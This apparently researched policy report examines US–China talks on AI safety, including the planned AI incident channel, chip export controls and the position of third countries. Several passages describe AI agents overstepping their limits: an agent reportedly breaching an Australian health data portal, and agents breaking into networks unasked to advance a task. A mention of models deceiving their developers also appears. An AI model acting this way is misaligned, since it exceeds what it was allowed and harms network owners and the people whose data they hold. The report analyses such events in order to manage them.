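# US–China talks on AI safety criteria and the place of third countries

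## What is being negotiated, and which countries are left out?

The United States and China, whose developers make almost all the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), are negotiating over the dangers of AI. After a summit in September 2026, VOA reported, they agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to open a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Events in one week that November then showed how much the outcome of the talks could affect other countries.

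On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that sellers of advanced AI chips would need new licences to ship them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass the chips on to other parts of the world (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day, and on 20 November Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". Neither government has published what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The one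 concrete item came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Discussion of these talks tends to conflate three problems. The first is the diplomatic problem of keeping two rival governments talking while they quarrel over chips and trade. The second is the technical and legal problem of finding tests and limits for powerful models that both governments could accept. The third is how other countries could take part in decisions that will bind them in practice, and how they could keep using technology they do not control.

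Progress on one of these need not bring progress on the others. The talks could continue for years without producing common criteria, since an incident channel needs little more than agreement on which events deserve a call. The experts VOA interviewed expected roughly that much and no comprehensive agreement. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. If the two sides did agree on criteria, third countries might be safer, but they might also have less freedom to act, because two powers that accept a limit share an interest in stopping others from exceeding it. Third countries' access to chips can also change overnight without any movement in the talks, as it did on 19 November.

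### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model may be considered a cheap, less capable option a year later. US officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. This is the Trump administration's official term for the whole technology and does not imply a system that surpasses humans.

Compute is the processing capacity on which AI runs, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Many of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a market that the American company Nvidia dominates. Training a model, in which the developer adjusts its internal parameters on huge amounts of data, takes thousands of the best chips working together. Running the finished model for users, called inference, can often use older or fewer chips. A country may therefore host enough compute to run AI models but too little to train them.

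Governments care about compute because they can see and count it, which is hard to do with data or algorithms. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can enforce its rules on a data centre inside its borders far more easily than on one abroad. A country that has data centres but no AI industry of its own might therefore still be able to govern AI through them.

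An export control is a legal requirement to obtain government permission before sending goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. The November rule covers both shipments to the five countries and transfers within them, so a foreign owner may need US permission to transfer a chip to another owner in the same country.

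Safety criteria are the stated tests, limits and duties that determine whether a developer may train or release a model and how others may use it. A criterion might require a developer to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards before release if the model scores above a set level, called a capability threshold. Safety criteria apply regardless of who owns the chips, unlike export controls, which determine who can get them. The two are linked in practice because one government uses chips as leverage over another, and because anyone enforcing a limit on training will look first at where the chips are.

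### Where the developers, chips and data centres are

Developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Poleg derives this from a database of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure covers only the models in that database, not all AI capability, but no third country has a comparable share.

Epoch AI is again the best current source on the chips themselves, and it estimates their distribution from customs records and domestic production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The American share is still growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. The newsletter also reports that China has 18%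 of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weak.

Lehdonvirta and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted places instead. In October 2023 they listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres whose capacity customers can rent) of the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies, and recorded which chips each one offered. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes the team's 2025 census, which added three European companies. The two methods give very different results.

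| Measure | United States | China | All others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2025 | 26 | 22 | 84 | ITPro |

The rest of the world has more than half of the sites but less than a fifth of the computing power. The shares differ because a census of cloud regions counts a site with a few chips from 2017 the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of new ones. In 2023 only nine regions worldwide offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. The cloud companies would not tell the Oxford team how many chips each region held, but the people the team interviewed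 generally thought that counting chips would show a larger American lead.

Host countries also control less of the compute on their territory than its location suggests. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that compute is abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. This is a first estimate from public data, but if it is even roughly right, Washington has legal authority over the operators of about half of this foreign capacity, including machines installed years ago that cannot be recalled through export licensing.

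China is in the talks even though it has only a tenth of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. But China has developers, cloud companies and chip designers under a single government, and they can keep working without American consent. Hardly any other country is in that position. By the Oxford team's strictest test, a domestic company operating AI data centres on domestic soil, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official quoted by VOA, adds that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

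However, neither power is self-sufficient. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

### Five positions among third countries

Here, a third country is any country other than the United States and China, and a non-aligned country is a third country that avoids committing to either power's bloc. Lehdonvirta and his colleagues sort countries by their chips alone, into a "Compute North" that can train models, a "Compute South" that can mainly run them and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI compute. To understand who has a say, it helps to consider also what each country can offer or withhold.

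US allies such as Britain, Germany, France, Japan and Australia have money, expertise and friendly relations with Washington, but little compute. Germany, Japan and France used to lead in scientific supercomputing but now play marginal roles in AI clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031. These allies' strongest source of influence is probably the European Union's market, since a developer that wants to sell there has to follow EU law wherever it trained its model.

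Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply parts of the chain that others cannot quickly replace. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix as suppliers of the memory that AI systems use. Epoch AI forecasts that without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output could drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. The three countries' close partnership with the United States limits how freely they can use their position, but both negotiating powers want what they supply.

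The Gulf states, chiefly Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, bring capital and energy. In the 2023 census they had seven cloud regions, but only one, in Saudi Arabia, offered GPUs. The census left out private clusters, so it may have missed some capacity. The region matters more for its money than for its computing capacity. In April 2026, Epoch AI listed a disruption of Gulf investment among the ways a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could hurt the AI industry.

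Another group is the non-aligned states with data centres, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil, India and South Africa. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, and shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after Washington announced the November rule. Thailand is on the list with the others, although it is a US treaty ally rather than a non-aligned state, and Trump signed a trade document with it on the same trip that took him to Shenzhen. The department evidently gave more weight to where it thought the chips might go next than to a country's ties with Washington.

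The largest group has almost no compute. It includes more than 150 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The 2025 census found public cloud AI compute in only one South American country, Brazil, and one African country, South Africa. The 2023 census recorded older GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but the two censuses covered different companies and chips, so it is hard to tell whether those countries lost capacity or the 2025 census just didn't count it. Countries in this group have little to bargain with except their votes in international bodies and their people who will use AI.

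### Excluded from what?

"Left out" can mean three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

A country is excluded from a decision when others settle a question that affects it without its participation. "The two of us" describes exactly this kind of exclusion. The procedure behind the chip rule is another example, because the Commerce Department issued it as an "interim final rule", which let the department skip the usual prior notice and public comment. Washington does not seem to be offering a wider forum either. At the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to the brief account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

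Exclusion from information is less visible and may do harm sooner. In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning through the planned US–China incident channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A breach in Australia would not meet that test. As an ally, Australia might well hear from Washington anyway, but Indonesia or Kenya would have less reason to expect a warning. Even a government that does not want to help write the rules needs to know if an AI agent has broken into its hospital network.

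A country is excluded from the technology itself if it cannot get chips, rented cloud capacity or models, or could lose them. A foreign government can unilaterally end much of the access that third countries have today, and host countries find such decisions hard to predict. The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the shipments, which encourages the five countries to let American firms build their data centres. Four days after announcing the rule, the administration appeared to change direction when Trump said of American companies and foreign data centres, "We're not going to allow that to happen."

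A country can escape one kind of exclusion and still face another. The Netherlands has ASML but no seat in the talks. Malaysia has data centres but had no formal chance to comment on the rule that now governs their supply. Observer status would give a country more information and perhaps a little more influence over decisions, but it would not supply it with chips. Most governments cannot solve the supply problem by building everything at home either. Brookings (2026) finds choke points at every layer, from minerals and energy to models, and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies and spreads the risk over several suppliers and partners.

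## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The two governments have agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. They have not published any limit on what a developer may build, any test for a model or any way to check on each other. The bigger claims of November 2026, about joint guardrails and human involvement in military operations, are based on spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent.

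Governments' own published accounts of the same meeting, called "readouts", often differ, so an item's reliability depends on who put it on record. The table below sorts the items, none of which is a treaty, into three grades. A written commitment is a specific undertaking that both governments have published. In a parallel statement, each government expresses much the same principle or intention, but the two have not published a specific undertaking. One side's claim is anything that only one government has put on record.

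| Date | Item | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI | Written commitment |
| November 2024 | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Parallel statement |
| May 2026 | Start a new AI dialogue | Parallel statement |
| September 2026 | Create the dialogue, with the next exchange in November | Written commitment |
| September 2026 | Open a channel for AI incidents | Written commitment |
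| September 2026 | Improve military crisis communication | Parallel statement |
| September 2026 | Call the technology "super intelligence" | One side's claim (US) |
| November 2026 | Draw up an action plan for the whole relationship | One side's claim (China) |
| November 2026 | Keep AI under human control | One side's claim (China) |
| November 2026 | Set minimum limits, or "joint guardrails" | One side's claim (US) |
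| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military operations | One side's claim (US) |

### From San Francisco to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and both governments' readouts recorded this. 李, a Chinese analyst, still treats that meeting as the origin of today's dialogue in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. The two foreign ministers settled the arrangements on 26 April 2024, and officials first met in Geneva on 14 May. China's foreign ministry led one delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the other. According to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*, the two sides never held a second session.

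Biden and Xi also affirmed, in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its own readout. This appears to be the only limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing. It is a statement of principle, with no procedure for verifying that either side abides by it. It leaves open how far AI may shape the decision before a human makes it, for example by interpreting radar data or ranking options for a commander.

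Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Busan in 2025, where, according to World Journal, they named AI as an area with good prospects for cooperation. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists as its first item an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days after the White House published it, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the presidents had also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

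Bessent spoke of such talks at about the same time, but with a more specific purpose. Guo wanted AI to serve the progress of civilisation and the common welfare of the international community, an aim broad enough to cover almost anything. Bessent was concerned with security, and wanted the two countries to agree on best practices that would keep the most advanced models away from "non-state actors", by which he presumably meant terrorists and criminals.

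### Two texts from one summit

Economic officials did the groundwork for the September summit. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed a way to notify each other of major AI incidents that reach the level of national security. They also proposed the AI dialogue. Diplomats and security officials had led the AI talks in 2024, but in 2026 Bessent and He, who also negotiate on tariffs, took over. This probably gives the talks a faster route to the presidents but may also expose them to trade disputes.

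Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, printed China's eight points in full in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The comparison below uses the American wording as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the official English version of the Chinese AI clauses from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It includes a few clauses on other subjects to help show how closely the AI clauses match.

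| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship | "Strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity | The same |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The sides agreed on "the establishment" of a China–US AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
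| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such clause |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of goods each way | A $30 billion reciprocal tariff cut |
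| Coal | China will import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | No such clause |

Apart from the name, the AI clauses in the White House and Beijing accounts match almost word for word. The Iran clauses differ more, since the White House described an absolute ban and Beijing described a promise that Iran has already made. Officials very likely negotiated the AI wording together, so the dialogue and the channel are the firmest items in the record.

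The two governments have made firm commitments, but these require very little of them. They undertook to "exchange views", which they could do without agreeing on anything. Both published clauses also omit the reference to national security from the New York talks, so neither sets a threshold for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

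The Chinese text also states, outside its eight points, that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments promised to speed up this work. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the Chinese text does not link it to AI. It could still matter for AI, since the two sides would probably use military contacts first after a military accident involving an autonomous system.

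### The name

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and he has said that all US documents will use "super intelligence" instead. After the September talks he wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House went further and listed the name among the things the two leaders had agreed on.

Beijing responded politely without agreeing. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing took the American position seriously and respected Washington's choice of words, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of what Xi thought. The later Chinese readout of the November meeting used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words but kept "artificial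 intelligence" for Xi's.

This disagreement has caused no obvious problems so far. But if an official later took "SI incident" to mean only an incident involving a system that surpasses humans, hardly any event would qualify for the channel. One sentence in the channel's rules defining the two names as equivalent could prevent this.

### What was written in Shenzhen, and what was said

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China published its readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), the same day. Little of it is about AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence as fields for more cooperation. The only joint decision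 in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

Beijing's readout does not mention guardrails or military AI. That is weak evidence that the presidents did not discuss them, because governments leave things out of readouts for many reasons. The readout also omits AI chips, although they were among the most closely watched subjects before the meeting, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* pointed out. The White House had not released its own readout when that article appeared, about a day after the meeting, so the public had to rely on Beijing's summary and whatever Trump and his officials chose to tell reporters for Trump's side of the conversation.

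On 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to set some limits on super intelligence, at least at a minimum. When the interviewer asked what "minimum" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*. At the White House the next day, he called the limits "joint guardrails". Taken together, the two remarks most plausibly mean that the presidents liked the idea of limits and left the content for later.

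Even so, the remark was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. KJZZ notes that he made it amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director, so he may have been addressing Americans as much as Beijing.

A day before the guardrails remark, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology at the APEC summit, according to VOA, though he added that "we have to watch it". This is compatible with wanting guardrails with Xi if he objects mainly to other governments having a say over American companies. He could then accept a limit that he and Xi set themselves.

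### Human control, human involvement and major operations

Bessent described the military understanding in more than one way in the same CNBC interview on 20 November. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters reported all three statements.

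These versions would permit different things. A rule for any military decision would cover a drone that selects a target on its own, but a rule for launching major operations would not if a human had ordered the drone's operation. The second rule might also exclude small border clashes, cyberattacks and electronic jamming, depending on what "major" means. Some of the most likely accidents between the two militaries would be of this kind, where machines act quickly and nobody has decided to start a conflict.

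The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is broader than the Lima statement but probably weaker. In 2024 the presidents spoke of human *control* over a single decision, the use of nuclear weapons, while Bessent spoke of human *involvement* in a much wider set of decisions. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war. He added that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents.

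The understanding Bessent described is also less certain. Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but it refers to AI in general and does not mention weapons. VOA reported the following week that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The simplest way for the two governments to make it firmer would be to publish the same sentence, as they did with the incident channel in September. They could also reaffirm the Lima statement, which a different American president made.

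Broader nuclear arms control looks further away. During the same trip, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia held their first three-way meeting and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Trump told Reuters he liked the idea of a common agreement to limit nuclear weapons but thought it would be very hard to reach.

### The November session and the Miami summit

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI in or by November, but neither specified who would take part. The Korea Times thought this probably referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept the promise on 19 November, when they spent a few minutes on AI in an hour-long meeting that also had to cover trade, Taiwan and drugs. The promise could also have meant that officials would hold a separate session of the new dialogue, with time to discuss how the dialogue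 should work.

It is unclear whether such a session took place. The Chinese readout does not mention one, although Xi did tell the meeting that communication between the two governments' teams needed to keep pace. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that a separate video meeting of officials on 13 November was the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which was set up after the May summit to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. The officials planned a working group on agriculture. The trade track had a named body, a dated meeting and a next step that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced publicly, and the AI dialogue would benefit from the same.

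The presidents plan to meet in December, for the fourth time this year, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. Both confirmed the plan in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The G20 clause in the September Chinese text is only about supporting and attending each other's summits, and it sets no AI agenda for Miami. The two sides could still bring unfinished work there, including the action plan, the military memorandum and the content of the guardrails. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so tariffs will also take up some of the presidents' attention.

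### What each government wants

Since May, American officials have said they want to keep advanced models away from non-state actors and to hear early about serious incidents. Since Shenzhen, they have also said they want some minimum limits. Their underlying aim is to stay ahead of China. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, any limit that slowed American developers would have to offer a great deal in return.

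Right after the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported, and that it did not want to integrate its AI development with China's. The administration also treats chip controls as a separate matter. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and the Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules three days before the presidents met.

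China's stated aims are broader. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI well. In the talks, he proposed that they exchange views on risks and benefits and jointly prevent misuse. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China wanted to fit the brakes before setting off, almost the opposite of Trump's image. 李, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, suggests a system for warnings and incident reports, red lines for high-risk behaviour, and later cooperation on research, standards and help for countries with less capacity. These are an analyst's proposals and go well beyond what Beijing has formally agreed to, but they come from an institution close to the government.

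Beijing's written commitments are as weak as Washington's, so it would be too simple to say that China wants rules and the United States does not. In the September and November texts, Beijing did not offer to restrain any Chinese developer, and calling for human control commits a government to little when nobody has defined the term. Trump dislikes restrictions on AI, but he has agreed to an incident channel and raised the idea of limits with Xi. The two governments' aims overlap most on misuse and on warnings about incidents, and officials could make progress there without settling who should lead the technology.

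China's red lines concern what it sees as containment. According to the Shenzhen readout, Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid a serious setback in relations, and Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. On technology, 李 argues that a responsible country should not use core technologies as bargaining chips or stretch the idea of national security to block the AI supply chain. China's commerce ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction with the November chip rule and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with it. Two days later, Xi took a softer line, saying the two sides should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating.

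## How would an AI incident channel work?

Washington and Beijing agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that the details were due for discussion on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), two days before that meeting neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Neither has published any details since the meeting.

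A full exchange would take six steps. A developer detects an event and reports it to its own government. Officials judge the event against a threshold and, if it is serious enough, send a message that the other government can authenticate. That government replies, and the two follow up until both understand what happened. At present, an exchange could easily fail before any message is sent, because neither government has a reliable way to learn of AI incidents from its own companies. Most public discussion is about the link between the two governments.

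### Detecting an event and reporting it at home

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither country seems to have such a nationwide system, although both have rules that partly cover this kind of reporting.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
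| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | State regulators | 72 hours |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, under rules that CISA has to issue |
| China's national cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators in China | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) or other authorities | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

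California's law comes closest to what Triolo has in mind, but it covers few events. An incident generally must involve death, injury or a catastrophe, although developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports go to a state office, which may forward them to the federal government. The 2022 federal law covers the victims of cyberattacks and does not require a developer to report an attack by its own model.

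China's rules require much faster reporting, and the reports reach the national regulator. However, the CAC wrote the rules for operators whose own networks have suffered harm, so it is less clear what a Chinese developer would have to report if its AI agent damaged a network abroad. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This shows official concern, but the plan is meant for emergency officials and does not require companies to report incidents.

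Because of these differences, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the Chinese government could hear about it from the victim within hours, while the US government might wait two weeks to hear from the developer, or never hear at all.

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, would open the channel anyway. They accept that poor domestic reporting could cause confusion but think that waiting for mature reporting systems would take too long. They are probably right, as long as neither government draws conclusions from the other's silence. Washington could also improve domestic reporting without a new law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, already has agreements with the main American developers to evaluate models before release, and it could ask them to add a promise to report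 incidents.

### Setting the threshold

The US proposed the national-security test that officials discussed in New York in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, but the published texts left it out. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that either government would quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

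Outside experts have proposed several more specific tests. Triolo's likely trigger is unauthorised access by an agent, which technicians can recognise before they know how much damage it will do. This test would also catch minor cases that few governments would consider urgent enough to wake a minister. After the breach of the Australian health portal, for example, OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had accessed any individual patient's records.

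Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or cause heavy losses, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Limiting the channel to such incidents would keep out trivial ones, but it would also exclude some events that call for a warning before any harm occurs. If criminals steal a powerful model, for example, it may be weeks before anyone is harmed. Karson and Koh include such thefts. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

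The governments could set more than one threshold. Technical staff could routinely exchange information about small intrusions and reserve urgent alerts for events that meet something like Karson and Koh's definition. A third level could follow Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, who told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Officials would then argue less about whether an event belongs in the channel, since the thresholds would mostly determine who reads the message and how soon.

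### Sending the message and getting an answer

The existing lines between the two governments are poorly suited to AI incidents. Karson and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that the people at either end are not AI specialists. They suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical support from CAISI, and that China's foreign ministry run the other with the CAC. Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. None of these proposals puts the US Treasury in charge of the channel, so Bessent would have to hand over what he negotiated.

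It is important that the officials at both ends of the channel have similar expertise. When officials met in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the mismatch for this and want both governments to pair senior officials with specialists. A similar mismatch in an incident channel could delay a response by hours, because a diplomat who receives a list of compromised servers has to find somebody who can use it. Choosing the agency may also take time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes overlapping mandates among the many agencies involved and suggests that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust.

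Neither government has said how it would authenticate a message. The recipient needs to know that the other government sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. A forged alert could itself cause a crisis, and AI has made it easy to imitate an official's voice on the telephone. Written messages protected by cryptographic keys would be safer than phone calls. The two sides could exchange the keys in person and test them every day.

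The first message could be short. It would need to cover what happened and when, which systems the incident affected, whether it was still going on, what the sender had done to stop it, and whom to contact. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to factual, technical information like this.

Replying to a warning is harder for China than for the United States. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that Chinese officials generally do not communicate with Washington in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Junior officials who spoke to a foreign government on their own initiative could face charges of foreign influence. The paper takes up an idea from Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text system that can acknowledge receipt without a formal reply. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that the warning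 had arrived and pass it to technicians while the leadership decided what to say.

For the last step, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes consultation and review after each incident. They base this partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. The dialogue would also develop the shared definitions that the channel lacks, so each review could improve the threshold for the next alert.

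### Accidents, stray agents, criminals and states

The value of a warning depends on the kind of event. In an accident, an AI system fails at its assigned task, as when faulty software shuts down equipment in another country. The channel suits accidents well because the operator usually knows what the system was supposed to do and has strong reason to explain quickly.

Unauthorised agent behaviour is more dangerous for relations between the two governments, and is probably where a channel could do the most good. Here an agent does something nobody asked for, such as breaking into a computer network to get information that would help with its task. The victim sees what looks like a competent hacking operation, and only the developer's records show that no person ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents accessed sensitive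 American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

When non-state actors attack, both governments want to stop them, but the evidence can wrongly implicate one of the governments. A criminal group in one country might use a model from the other to attack a target in a third. A government that warns of such an attack may also have to admit that it has lost track of a dangerous model or cannot control people on its territory.

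Because a state that orders an attack will not announce it, Karson and Koh would send clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms. In one case, reported on 4 December 2026 in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to enter government systems, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes hacking and accused unnamed parties of spreading disinformation to smear it. The two governments could have exchanged the accusation and the denial through an incident channel, but neither would have learned much.

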